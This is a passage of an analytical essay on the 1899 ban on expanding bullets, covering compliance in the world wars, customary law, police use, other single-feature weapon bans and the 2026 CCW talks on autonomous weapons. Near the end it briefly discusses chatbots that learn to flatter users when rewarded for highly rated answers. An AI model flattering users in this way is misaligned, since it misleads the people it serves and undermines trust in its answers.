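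The recall looks like restraint by a state with no legal duty to withdraw the bullet, but the army also had a technical reason, because the Mark IV's jacket could stick in the barrel. Public opinion also favoured the recall, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Parks is right that British forces did not use the Mark III in South Africa, but the army had already withdrawn that bullet, and the relevant ones were the Marks IV and V. He adds that some New Zealand soldiers may have brought small amounts of expanding ammunition without permission and that Boer guerrillas allegedly used hunting cartridges, though neither would have broken the treaty.

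The War Office still planned to issue expanding ammunition for "savage" war and jacketed ammunition for "civilised" war, an arrangement that some British commentators had thought absurd. Production of expanding bullets also continued in India. The reciprocity clause would have permitted all of this if Britain had been a party.

According to Chas, Britain had abandoned every plan to use expanding bullets in combat by the time it joined the declaration on 30 August 1907. Its military delegates had advised joining only if the ban was universal, because they feared meeting an enemy whose new bullets had "high stopping efficiency". The United States stayed out, but by then the ban covered all the great powers of Europe.

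Britain also gave up expanding bullets in colonial campaigns, where the treaty would still have allowed them, so the treaty alone cannot explain the decision. Chas points to the bullet's reputation, which had become so bad that a government could expect criticism for using it anywhere. Britain may also have wanted to avoid keeping two kinds of rifle ammunition, and may have been swayed by the prospect of a better jacketed bullet, which arrived with the Mark VII in 1910.

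### Compliance in the two world wars

In August 1914 Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia, France, Belgium, Serbia and Britain were all parties to the declaration, so it applied to most of the fighting. On a literal reading it lapsed in April 1917 at the latest, when the United States, which was not a party, entered the war. It may never have applied to the war that began in September 1939, because Poland does not appear on the Dutch list of parties and Britain and France went to war on Poland's side.

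Most soldiers in both wars still fired jacketed bullets. Coupland and Loye knew of no proven violation in the declaration's first hundred years, and Parks agrees that armies generally complied. This record is good, but some of it comes from periods when the declaration imposed no duty. It also leaves out the colonial and civil wars in which a party could have used expanding bullets without violating the declaration.

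A violation would have been hard to prove. The surgeon Clinton Dent, whom Chas quotes, warned in 1900 that any fast bullet could have an "explosive" effect in some circumstances, so a terrible wound was poor evidence of an illegal bullet. A captured cartridge was better evidence, but a single soldier might have filed the bullet himself, and the declaration made nobody responsible for investigating. The absence of proven cases is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than it would be under a treaty with inspectors. Large-scale use would have been much harder to hide, because it would have left factory orders and millions of cartridges.

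The best-documented exception is Germany's use of the *B-Patrone*, a 7.92 mm observation round meant for use in the air, during the Second World War. According to Parks, the German High Command let snipers on the Eastern Front shoot at soldiers with it. The bullet held a small charge that went off on impact to show airmen where their shots were landing, and when it hit a person, it exploded inside the body.

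Parks treats this as an exception to compliance with the 1899 declaration, but the 1868 St Petersburg declaration fits much better. The bullet weighed far less than 400 grammes and carried an explosive charge, as the 1868 text describes. It did not have a bare tip or a slit jacket, and it burst instead of spreading. Someone could argue that a bursting bullet also "expands", but the governments of 1899 already had a treaty on explosive bullets and were adding a ban on a different kind.

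Trobec explains that an ordinary bullet, including an expanding one, has only the energy of its motion, which both carries it to the target and makes the wound. An explosive bullet has a second store of energy that only increases the damage. Trobec thinks the delegates of 1868 considered this addition useless.

Lawyers sometimes group exploding bullets with expanding ones. The Case Matrix Network's guide to proving the modern crime of using expanding bullets includes bullets that explode on impact. It cites as authority a 1998 memorandum in which the US Army concluded that the law of war forbids firing at people with a bullet that will explode on hitting the body. But the Army did not classify such a bullet as an expanding one in the memorandum.

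The German snipers may not have broken a treaty in force. Like the 1899 declaration, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 applied only to wars among its own parties, and by then the war included many states that had never joined it. Germany could have argued that neither treaty bound it, though it would have been harder to argue that the separate rule against superfluous injury didn't apply. If the snipers broke any bullet treaty, it was most likely the 1868 one, so Coupland and Loye's statement about the 1899 declaration still holds.

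The case also shows a weakness in judging ammunition only by its intended purpose. The lawyer William Boothby, whom Trobec follows, thinks the modern rule on explosive bullets should depend on what a weapon was designed for. That rule would allow the *B-Patrone*, because its designers meant it for air combat. The offence was the later decision to give it to snipers, which only a rule about use would prohibit.

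### Why armies complied

Parks gives three practical reasons for the armies' restraint. Jacketed bullets worked more reliably, particularly in machine guns. Armies saw no military need for anything else, apart from related types such as tracer and armour-piercing rounds. They also wanted to keep few types of ammunition in their supply system.

The first reason has good support. The bullets that General Gatacre's men filed down in Sudan tended to jam during rapid fire, and jams are a bigger problem for a machine gun than for a rifleman, who can clear the breech by hand. The German snipers are also a small test of Parks's theory. A sniper usually fires one careful shot at a time, and the German forces already had the observation rounds in stock, so neither reliability nor supply was an obstacle. The High Command then authorised a crueller bullet, as the theory would predict, though this is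 only one case and involves a different kind of bullet.

The claim that armies saw no need for expanding bullets is weaker. Britain insisted in 1899 that it needed them, and for several years it was willing to put up with two supply systems. In 1907 its military advisers still feared that an enemy might have expanding bullets. More recently, some American troops complained that their M855 rifle bullet was ineffective at close range and that fighting in cities required a different one.

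Parks's reasons also don't explain why armed forces sometimes took trouble to follow the wording of the ban. The US Navy paid to have the tips of its MatchKing bullets closed in 1988, although the United States was not a party to the ban and the open tip was harmless. The Navy would not have done this if it had cared only about reliability and supply.

Practical convenience probably explains most of the compliance, and the ban explains some of the rest. Jacketed bullets could turn over or break apart in the body, so an army that wanted to cause more severe wounds could cause some of them legally, which made the ban easier to obey.

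### The treaty's parties and the customary rule

Sources disagree about how many states have joined. The safest figure comes from the Netherlands, which receives the states' notices and keeps the official list. Its treaty database names 35 existing states and three that have since dissolved, such as Austria-Hungary, so anyone can check the count. Parks gives 34, as do Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, who add 6 states that took over a predecessor's obligations to 28 that joined in the early twentieth century. The Swedish database lagen.nu gives 59, without a list that would explain the difference. No state on the Dutch list has withdrawn.

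Even 35 parties make up less than a fifth of the world's states, and the reciprocity clause still applies to them. Russia and Ukraine are both parties, for example, but North Korea is not, and its troops began fighting on Russia's side in 2024. Read literally, the declaration then stopped binding Russia and Ukraine in their war with each other.

Rule 77 of the International Committee of the Red Cross's study of customary law, edited by Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, prohibits expanding bullets in both wars between states and civil wars, with no reciprocity clause. If the study is right, the ban now protects Ukrainian soldiers no matter who fights beside the Russians, and it also protects rebels, whom the 1899 text did not cover.

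A custom becomes law only if states generally follow it and do so because they think the law requires it. The reason armies complied therefore affects whether Rule 77 reflects customary law. If armies avoid expanding bullets only because the bullets jam, their practice does not create a legal duty.

Defenders of the rule can point to the British, Australian and Canadian military manuals. Chas finds the ban in all three, although each explains it differently. The British manual stresses that expanding bullets cause unnecessarily serious injuries, while the Australian one treats them as an example of weapons designed or altered to cause unnecessary suffering. The Canadian manual calls them indiscriminate, which is strange, because a bullet that stops in its target is less likely to hit somebody else.

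The American government criticised the Red Cross study's methods in 2007. It said that manuals cannot replace evidence of what armies do in operations, and that the study gave too much weight to non-binding UN resolutions. This is a reasonable general complaint, but on expanding bullets the manuals mostly match what armies do, and the remaining dispute is about why they do it.

### The Rome Statute and the question of intent

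The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, made the use of expanding bullets a war crime. It copied the 1899 wording, including the examples of an incomplete or cut jacket, but left out the reciprocity clause. A commentary in the Case Matrix Network's guide says the crime covers both bullets manufactured to expand and ordinary bullets that soldiers cut open on the battlefield.

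The guide also lists shotguns and bullets that tumble early as evidence. These examples come from a German handbook and go well beyond the statute's wording. A court that accepted them could treat much standard rifle ammunition as criminal, so prosecutors would probably find them hard to rely on.

At first the crime existed only in wars between states. In 2010, at Kampala, the court's member states extended it to civil wars for members that accept the amendment. They attached a statement that a person commits this crime only by using the bullets to "uselessly aggravate suffering or the wounding effect", and that customary law already reflected this limit.

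Suppose a soldier in a civil war shoots a hostage-taker with a hollow-point bullet because a jacketed one might go through him and kill the hostage. Under the 2010 statement this is not a crime, but it would be if the soldier used the same bullet to make wounded enemies suffer more. A prosecutor must therefore prove the soldier's purpose, not just the type of bullet. The court's official elements for the earlier crime, which covers wars between states, are a little less demanding, because they require only that the soldier knew the bullets would uselessly aggravate suffering, not that the soldier intended it.

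The criminal rule's definition still includes the bullet's behaviour, but a court must also decide what counts as useless suffering, a judgement the majority at The Hague had hoped to avoid. This moves the rule some way towards what Crozier wanted in 1899.

### The American position and the replies to it

In 2013 the US Defense Department, working with the State Department, reviewed the question and confirmed its view that the 1899 ban is not customary law. Its 2015 *Law of War Manual* states that expanding bullets, like any other weapon, are unlawful only if they are calculated to cause superfluous injury. The manual cites Crozier's complaint that the conference condemned the dum-dum without evidence, and gives that lack of evidence as the reason the United States never joined the ban.

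Besides this history, the manual has three main arguments:

- Armies have avoided expanding bullets for technical and military reasons, such as safety and the risk of malfunction, so their restraint does not show that they think the bullets inhumane.
- Police forces use them widely, which suggests that states do not regard them as needlessly cruel.
- States have interpreted the Rome Statute as punishing only the use of expanding bullets that are also calculated to cause superfluous injury.

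The first is close to Parks's account and has the same strengths and gaps. It also does not account for the states that have written the ban into their manuals as law.

The third has real support in the 2010 statement, especially in its reference to customary law. But a crime can be narrower than the prohibition behind it. Many countries forbid all driving above the speed limit but send people to prison only for dangerous driving, and speeding is still illegal there. The states at Kampala were deciding when to punish an individual, and they did not say that an army may issue expanding rifle bullets if its intentions are good.

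*Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2017), an article in the Red Cross's journal, discusses two opposing arguments about police use of expanding bullets. Some people argue that if the police can use them, soldiers should be allowed to as well. Critics of the police argue that if a bullet is too cruel for war, no government should fire it at its own citizens. The International Court of Justice said in 1949 that considerations of humanity are "even more exacting in peace than in war", which seems to support both sides. The article responds that police and soldiers usually fire different bullets, under very different rules.

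### Why police may use expanding bullets

Police forces in New York, France and Switzerland, among many others, use expanding bullets, mostly in pistols. A pistol bullet carries much less energy than a rifle bullet. The article gives 490 joules at the muzzle for a common 9 mm police cartridge and 3,136 for the expanding .303. (The .303 figure is higher than the roughly 2,550 joules that the Mark II's weight and speed imply, but even the lower figure is five times the pistol's.)

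It also estimates that the jacketed .303 left about 20 per cent of its energy in the body and the dum-dum about 80 per cent. Multiplying these out gives a rough comparison:

| Bullet | Energy at the muzzle | Share left in the body | Energy left in the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| .303, full metal jacket | 3,136 J | 20% | about 630 J |
| .303, dum-dum | 3,136 J | 80% | about 2,500 J |
| 9 mm police bullet, expanding | 490 J | 100% at most | 490 J at most |

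By these figures, a police bullet that expands and stops in the body transfers less energy to it than the legal military bullet that Britain thought too weak. The figures use each bullet's energy at the muzzle, and energy is only a rough guide to damage. But the gap between the pistol bullet and the dum-dum is so large that better figures are unlikely to close it.

Medical data support the comparison. Coupland and Loye estimated that, with surgery available, a 500-joule wound to the abdomen kills about 12 per cent of people, and a 3,000-joule wound kills more than 50 per cent, perhaps nearly 90. In Red Cross records of patients who reached competent care after a few hours, Coupland found that mortality from abdominal wounds stayed below 20 per cent up to about 1,100 joules of transferred energy, then rose steeply to 60 per cent at 1,400 joules and 80 per cent at 1,500.

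The energy argument does not cover every police shooting. In March 2000 a Swiss police sniper killed an armed man who had seriously wounded an officer and barricaded himself in his flat. The sniper used an expanding bullet from a military rifle, which is much closer to what the 1899 delegates had in mind.

The case for letting police use expanding bullets depends on the situations in which they shoot. A police officer usually wants to stop a suspect instantly, before the suspect can shoot back or kill a hostage. An expanding bullet is more likely to do that and less likely to pass through him and hit a bystander. The law also lets police fire in far fewer situations than soldiers. Under the UN's principles on the use of firearms, officers may intentionally kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". A soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep or walking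 away, unless he has surrendered or is already hors de combat. If soldiers used expanding bullets, they would therefore inflict worse wounds on many people who were not about to kill anyone.

The argument that expanding bullets protect bystanders is harder to limit to the police, because soldiers also fight in crowded streets. According to the article, the duty to spare civilians and the duty not to cause combatants unnecessary suffering have equal rank, so an army may not reduce the danger to civilians by wounding soldiers more severely. This is roughly the opposite of Greenwood's view. Equal rank does not settle the matter, since suffering that saves a bystander is arguably not unnecessary. The stronger reply is that most battlefield shots have no civilian behind the target, while an army that issues expanding bullets would fire them at every target.

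### Hostage rescues and soldiers acting as police

The difference between police and soldiers is less clear when soldiers do police work. According to the US manual, American forces have used expanding bullets in counter-terrorism and hostage rescue, sometimes during armed conflicts. Trobec describes exceptions for law enforcement and counterinsurgency and thinks changing circumstances have made the bullets relevant to armies again.

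*Permitted for law enforcement purposes* accepts a narrow exception. Following the lawyer Nils Melzer, it argues that police rules should govern a planned hostage rescue even when the hostage-takers are enemy fighters, because the aim is to save people rather than gain a military advantage. The soldiers could then use expanding bullets but would also have to follow the police rules' stricter limits on killing.

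It would not extend this to ordinary troops. A soldier in occupied territory may have to stop an attack on civilians and fight off an ambush on the same day. Giving him two kinds of bullet and telling him to use the expanding ones only for the first task would be very complicated and would probably lead to illegal use.

Counterinsurgency is a much riskier exception. Chas discusses a modern argument for using expanding bullets against suicide bombers and notes that it closely resembles Britain's 1899 argument that ordinary bullets would not stop a determined "fanatic". Police rules could reasonably apply to a man about to set off a bomb in a crowd. But an exception for every enemy an army considers fanatical would have allowed the dum-dum in the wars that made it notorious.

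### Hollow-point bullets in military pistols

In 2015 the US Defense Department opened a competition for a new service pistol that could fire expanding bullets, and the army later bought hollow-point cartridges for the winning design. Soldiers carry this pistol in ordinary combat, so the argument from police rules does not cover its bullets as it does those used in a hostage rescue.

The energy argument applies equally to military pistols. A 9 mm hollow-point is just as powerful when a soldier fires it as when a police officer does, and it probably wounds less severely than many legal rifle bullets. But it plainly fits the wording of the 1899 declaration, which makes no exception for pistols. The article concedes that police ammunition violates the letter of the declaration while respecting its spirit, so it is difficult to condemn the same ammunition in a military pistol except by insisting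 on the letter.

One solution would be to replace the description of the bullet with a limit on the energy it transfers. The Swiss draft protocol of the 1990s would have banned bullets that, fired from 25 metres or more, transferred over 20 joules per centimetre to the body in the first 15 centimetres. The article favours a rule of this general kind. But the Swiss limit allows only 300 joules over those 15 centimetres (20 × 15). A pistol bullet that hit with 450 joules would exceed the limit if it transferred more than two-thirds of its energy in that distance, and expanding bullets are designed to transfer their energy early. The limit might therefore have banned some of the ammunition that the energy argument is used to defend.

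Rule 77 could also change without a new treaty. States began using small explosive shells against aircraft and vehicles in the twentieth century, and Trobec describes how the 1868 ban on explosive bullets shrank, with little protest, to cover mainly their use against people. If more armies issue hollow-point pistol bullets and other governments do not object, Rule 77 could similarly narrow to cover only rifle ammunition. The 1899 declaration would still forbid its parties to use the pistol bullets in wars among themselves. A United States ally that had joined the declaration would then have to decide whether its soldiers could carry them, and the reciprocity clause would release it from the declaration in any war the United States joined.

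## Other bans on a single weapon feature, including proposals for autonomous weapons

Governments have banned other weapons for one feature while leaving similar weapons legal. The conference that banned expanding bullets in 1899 also banned shells for spreading poison gas. In 1980, the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned weapons that wound with fragments X-rays cannot detect, and in 1995 its members added a ban on lasers designed to blind. Countries on both sides broke the gas ban in the First World War, but nobody seems to have broken the other two.

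| Rule | What it forbids | What it leaves legal | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1899 | Projectiles whose sole object is to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas | Gas from cylinders, and shells that also do something else | Unknown in 1899, considerable by 1915 | Collapsed |
| Undetectable fragments, 1980 | Weapons whose primary effect is to injure with such fragments | Plastic or glass parts that wound incidentally | Almost none, since metal works as well | No known violation |
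| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers with permanent blinding as a designed combat function | Rangefinders, dazzlers, and lasers that blind by accident | Some, but other weapons could do the job | No confirmed use in battle |

### The gas declaration and the word "sole"

The word "sole" was there for a good reason. Ordinary high-explosive shells also give off poisonous fumes, and a ban on every shell that released harmful gas might have covered most modern artillery. But the word also made a gas shell legal if it had any second purpose. In October 1914 German guns at Neuve-Chapelle fired shrapnel shells with an irritant powder packed around the metal balls. The following April, near Ypres, German troops released chlorine from thousands of cylinders, and a cylinder is not a projectile. (A separate Hague rule against poison arguably covered the chlorine anyway.)

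These are clear cases of substitution, but the loopholes don't explain why the ban collapsed. By 1916 both sides were firing shells filled mainly with gas, which the declaration forbade on almost any reading. Gas sank into trenches and dugouts that shrapnel could not reach, and no legal weapon could reach them as effectively. Better drafting would probably have delayed gas warfare by months at most.

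Nobody in 1899 could have weighed the military advantage of gas shells, because the shells did not yet exist. Captain Mahan, who opposed the ban, said that people had always called new weapons barbarous and that armies had adopted them anyway. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015), a long study of such bans, opens with this remark. Armies did go on to use gas despite the ban, but the pattern Mahan described has not held for blinding lasers.

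In 1925 governments tried again with the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poisonous gases in war however an army delivers them. It drops the word "sole" and the reference to projectiles.

### Fragments that nobody wanted and lasers that some did

The 1980 ban, a single sentence, covers only weapons whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes it more broadly, as covering any weapon that leaves undetectable fragments. Its example is a bullet that leaves shards of glass in the body. The glass adds no military advantage, but it is harder to remove because surgeons cannot find it on an X-ray. A landmine with a plastic case can still be legal if the blast does most of the damage, even though surgeons have the same trouble finding the plastic.

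Armies gave up almost nothing under this ban. Steel fragments disable a soldier just as well, and no army had come to depend on glass or plastic ones. The perfect record is therefore weak evidence about whether a feature ban can hold when somebody wants the feature.

The laser ban is a better test. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering a blinding laser for sale, and the US Army had been close to producing one. Such a weapon could silently incapacitate a gunner from long range. But a bullet or shell could also stop him, and an army that only wanted to disable his gunsight could aim a laser at the optics. The ban allows lasers to be used this way, because it does not cover blinding that happens as a side effect of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment.

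The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans lasers designed to blind as their sole combat function "or as one of their combat functions", so adding a rangefinder to a blinding weapon does not make it legal. The 1899 declaration on gas had made the mistake of covering only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas. The protocol also bans transferring blinding lasers to anyone else, while the 1899 declarations did not ban transfers.

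The rule still depends on what the designer meant the laser to do. A beam spreads as it travels, and at long range its intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance. A dazzler built to cause temporary glare at 400 metres would be about 16 times as intense at 100 metres ((400 ÷ 100)²), where it might blind somebody permanently. The protocol would still allow this weapon, although it requires armies to take feasible precautions against such accidents. Legal bullets can likewise cause the kind of wound associated with dum-dums.

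### Why some bans last

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a weapons ban's success depends on whether states want it and whether they can make it work. States want a ban when a weapon seems horrible compared with its military value. In Scharre and Lamberth's view, military value is the most important factor. A workable ban needs a clear line, a practical way for armies to obey it, some way to check whether others are obeying, and agreement among the countries needed for it to succeed. Scharre and Lamberth think the "no gas" rule and the laser ban work partly because everyone can understand them.

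The historical cases include expanding bullets, which do well on the practical half of the test. An incomplete jacket was easy to recognise, every large army already had jacketed ammunition, and a captured cartridge was decent evidence of a violation. The governments disagreed about the bullet's military value. Britain thought it useful, most of the others had no plans for it, and their votes roughly followed this division.

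According to Scharre and Lamberth, fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies in the heat of war, not international disapproval. The history of gas fits this theory well. Italy used gas in the 1930s against Ethiopians who could not retaliate with it, while the European powers held large stocks in the Second World War and did not use them against each other on the battlefield. The theory is less able to explain why Britain later gave up expanding bullets even in colonial campaigns, where its enemies could hardly retaliate with their own. The bullet's bad reputation seems to have had some influence.

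Watts argues that a weapon's characteristics affect how easily it can be regulated. Armies resist rules on weapons that are effective, that they have already deployed widely, or that cause wounds their doctors know how to treat. Notorious weapons are easier to regulate. The record on novel weapons is mixed. Powerful states often try to restrict weapons that could upend the existing order, but Watts says they rarely succeed.

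The criterion about doctors fits the two CCW bans very well, since surgeons cannot easily find glass in a wound or repair a burnt retina. It fits expanding bullets less well, because although their wounds were terrible, army surgeons had for decades amputated limbs hit by soft lead. The other criteria also give mixed results. The dum-dum's notoriety favoured a ban, but Britain already used and valued the bullet, which counted against one. The criteria therefore describe the dispute at The Hague fairly accurately but do not predict its outcome.

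Such lists generally have this problem, because with six criteria, no fixed weights and only a few dozen weapons, almost any result can be explained afterwards. Two of the eight criteria listed by the lawyer Rebecca Crootof, and summarised by Scharre and Lamberth, seem more useful for prediction. Narrow bans that define exactly what is forbidden are more successful, and states resist giving up a weapon that is the only way to achieve some goal. The second criterion distinguishes the three cases in the table, since armies had good alternatives to glass fragments and tolerable ones to blinding lasers, but no good alternative to gas in 1915.

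Scharre and Lamberth count a ban as successful if it restrains what states do, even imperfectly. The ban on expanding bullets succeeded by that measure, but it did much less to prevent severe wounds.

### Banning a weapon before anyone has used it

Armies may also find a weapon easier to give up before it reaches the battlefield, because they have not yet built their tactics around it. But at that stage campaigners have no victims to point to, and governments can dismiss the danger as speculation. Campaigners can respond by comparing the new weapon to an older one. Opponents of blinding lasers compared them with chemical weapons, and in 1899 it helped that expanding bullets resembled the explosive ones banned in 1868. British troops had already used expanding bullets in war, however, so the 1899 ban was not a case of early regulation.

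An early rule may also be worth having even if it fails, because later treaties can build on it. The five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons lapsed, but in 1907 governments added "by whatever means" to the rule against bombarding undefended towns so that it covered attack from the air. The gas declaration failed completely, but governments agreed on a much better text in 1925.

It is hard to know how much the failed 1899 declaration contributed to the 1925 protocol. The protocol's drafters at least learned from it which words to leave out, but governments had by then seen years of gas warfare and might have written the same protocol without the declaration.

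### Defining autonomous weapons by what they can do

An autonomous weapon can find, choose and attack a target without a person intervening. Governments have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years. On 4 September 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all the convention's members, adopted a report with a set of "elements" for a future agreement. The group had met formally for 30 days since 2024 to work on it.

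EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's definition, which covers any weapons and technology that, working together, are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and no operator stepping in. The definition determines which weapons the other elements apply to, but is not itself a ban.

The word "capable" makes the definition depend on what a system can do. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the meeting, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that a system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude a weapon from the definition by saying that its autonomous mode is a backup. The group had considered proposals to include such criteria but did not adopt them. The definition deliberately departs from the older treaties, whose bans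 depended on a gas shell's sole object, a fragment weapon's primary effect and a laser's designed function.

The drawback is that a definition based on capability is broad. An air-defence gun that can fire at aircraft by itself may fall under it even if the crew always approves each shot. The group's text partly addresses this by excluding systems that attack a specific group of targets chosen by people. The chair gave the example of a particular formation identified by the soldiers planning the attack. If the soldiers only tell the weapon to look for a class of target, such as any tank in a valley, and the weapon decides which ones to hit, the definition still covers it.

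The definition is harder to apply to networks, where one sensor may spot the target, a second may confirm it and a third system may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components, while the adopted wording requires only that the parts operate together. EJIL: Talk! explains the difference with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the older wording. The chair said the new phrase means the same as the old one. EJIL: Talk! doubts this and warns that states might have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon.

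Nobody can point to autonomy in a weapon the way the 1899 delegates could point to a bullet's jacket, because autonomy may be spread over several machines or depend on a software setting.

### Forbidding unpredictable weapons or weapons that hunt people

Most proposals would ban only those autonomous weapons that have certain features. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has pressed for two such limits for years. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) comments on the July 2026 draft, which predates the last round of changes.

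That draft would forbid using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. It also called for the weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. This is closer to an effect-based rule than to a design-specific ban. The word "unpredictable" also has the same weakness as "easily" in the 1899 text, because neither text says how to measure it.

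Testing can help estimate a weapon's error rate, but states would still have to agree on what rate is acceptable, and for which targets. If a weapon chose no wrong targets in 300 independent trial attacks, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent (3 ÷ 300, with 95 per cent confidence). That limit holds only where the battlefield resembles the trials, which is presumably why the draft asked for tests in realistic and varied conditions.

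The second limit, which the July draft did not contain, is on targeting people. The ICRC proposed a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" would trigger, or whose target profile represents people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not risk hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also worries that police and criminals would acquire them.

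The proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people is much closer to the ban on expanding bullets. It restricts one feature, the kind of target the weapon recognises, and would still allow autonomous attacks on missiles, radars and warships. It goes further than the 1899 text by covering development as well as use. Armies would also have a substitute, because a human operator could choose the target whenever it was a person. But this substitute works worst where the radio link is jammed, and jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy.

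Crozier would have looked for ways around this ban. For example, a designer might program a drone to recognise rifles or motorcycles and say that it attacks equipment. The ICRC's wording helps by covering weapons "designed or used" to be triggered by people, but lawyers could still dispute whether a rifle's profile represents the person carrying it. A related ICRC proposal would narrow the gap by allowing autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would rule out autonomous attacks on a civilian bus that has carried troops, which may be a legal target for an hour but return to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. The proposal would not settle the case of the rifle, which is also military by nature.

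### What the talks had produced by late 2026

The adopted report was weaker than its supporters wanted. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch agreed in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text left out some of the progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

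Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the text only restates states' existing duties. It did not want the elements to become the basis of a binding treaty, and it noted that nothing in them requires anyone to share source code or training data. Russia saw no convincing case for any new prohibition and thought autonomous weapons could make it easier to follow the law of war.

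The UN General Assembly had asked the expert group to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations", and a CCW review conference in Geneva was due to decide on them in November. The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 parties instead gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument. They will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

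Press accounts disagree about who blocked a treaty mandate. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) blames Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and JURIST blame both Russia and the United States. The United States preferred voluntary norms, so it probably would not have accepted a treaty mandate even if Russia had.

The theories would have predicted this. Major military powers expect a lot from autonomous weapons, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether an army had switched the feature off. Procedure also mattered. In 1899 the majority could adopt its text without Britain, which joined eight years later. The CCW works by consensus, so the states that most want a weapon can stop negotiations from starting. The 98 could copy the campaign against landmines, which left the CCW and produced a separate treaty in 1997.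 They would get a text sooner, but without the armies that matter most, and with no certainty that those armies' states would join later, as Britain did.

### Whether a written ban is fragile without enforcement

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of law and military technology, uses the example of expanding bullets to argue that treaty rules on military AI would be fragile without enforcement.

The record of compliance supports this only in part. The declaration on expanding bullets had no inspectors or court, yet a century passed without a proven violation, largely because armies had little reason to break it. The gas declaration supports Trabucco's argument much better, since it was just as unenforced and armies broke it as soon as they expected to gain from doing so.

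Enforcement would not have closed the main gap in the bullet ban either. The usual reading of the text did not cover bullets that turn over or break up, so inspectors could have examined the Mark VII or the M193 and found no violation. When states did add criminal punishment, they also narrowed the rule by requiring prosecutors to prove the soldier's state of mind as well as the type of bullet.

The warning probably fits military AI better than the example behind it does. Armies stand to gain more from autonomy than they did from expanding bullets, and violations of a ban would be easier to hide. A soldier in 1914 could check an enemy cartridge for an expanding bullet by looking at its tip, whereas a captured drone may show that it was able to attack by itself, but not whether a person approved the strike.

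## Whether a dangerous feature of an AI system can be separated from useful ones

The delegates of 1899 could name the incomplete jacket, locate it on a cartridge and tell a factory to close it without ruining the rifle. In AI, people use the word "feature" for anything from a piece of the network to a setting in the software around it, so some features can be named, located and changed without ruining the rest of the system, while others meet almost none of these conditions.

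### Five kinds of feature

| Kind of feature | Example | Can a rule name it? | Can anyone locate it? | Can the developer remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural part | A memory built into the network | Yes | In the model's code | Usually only by training a new model |
| Training method | Rewarding answers that users rate highly | Yes | In the developer's records | From the next model, not from this one |
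| Learned ability | Finding flaws in software | Loosely, by the task | Rarely | In part, often with damage to related abilities |
| Interface behaviour | Speaking in a voice that passes for human | Yes | In what users see and hear | Mostly, though the ability behind it may remain |
| Permission | Internet access | Yes | In the software around the model | Yes, by changing a setting |

An architectural part is the closest match to a bullet's jacket, since an engineer can delete it from the design by changing a few lines of code. Deleting it from a trained model is harder, because training adjusted all the other weights with the part in place, and the model will probably work badly without it. A network trained without the part may also learn to do that part's job some other way.

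Training methods are hard to trace. Suppose a law forbade developers to reward a chatbot for answers that users rate highly, because this encourages flattery. An inspector could look for the method in the developer's records but could hardly find it by examining the model. If the model flattered users, that would be weak evidence of a violation, since it might have learned to do so from ordinary text. For the same reason, a developer could obey the ban and still produce a chatbot that flatters users.

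An AI model learns an ability in training; developers don't install it. A rule therefore has to define the ability by the task the model can do, and a tester has to check for it by trying the model on examples of that task.

Interface behaviours and permissions are the easiest features to remove and also the easiest to restore. General Gatacre needed a large workforce to file jacketed bullets into expanding ones, but a developer can restore a model's internet access by changing one setting, and people outside the company may never notice.

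### A theory of dual-use technology

Political scientists have developed a theory of arms control for technologies with both military and civilian uses, based on two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology.

Governments need closer inspections to catch cheating when a weapon looks like a civilian product. If the technology is also in use everywhere, those inspections will expose many other military and commercial secrets. Negotiators then have almost nothing to agree on, because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal too much.

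Anti-satellite weapons are hard to separate from useful spacecraft. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on these weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both countries had come to depend on satellites for much else. Uranium enrichment is just as ambiguous, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so governments have been willing to let inspectors in.

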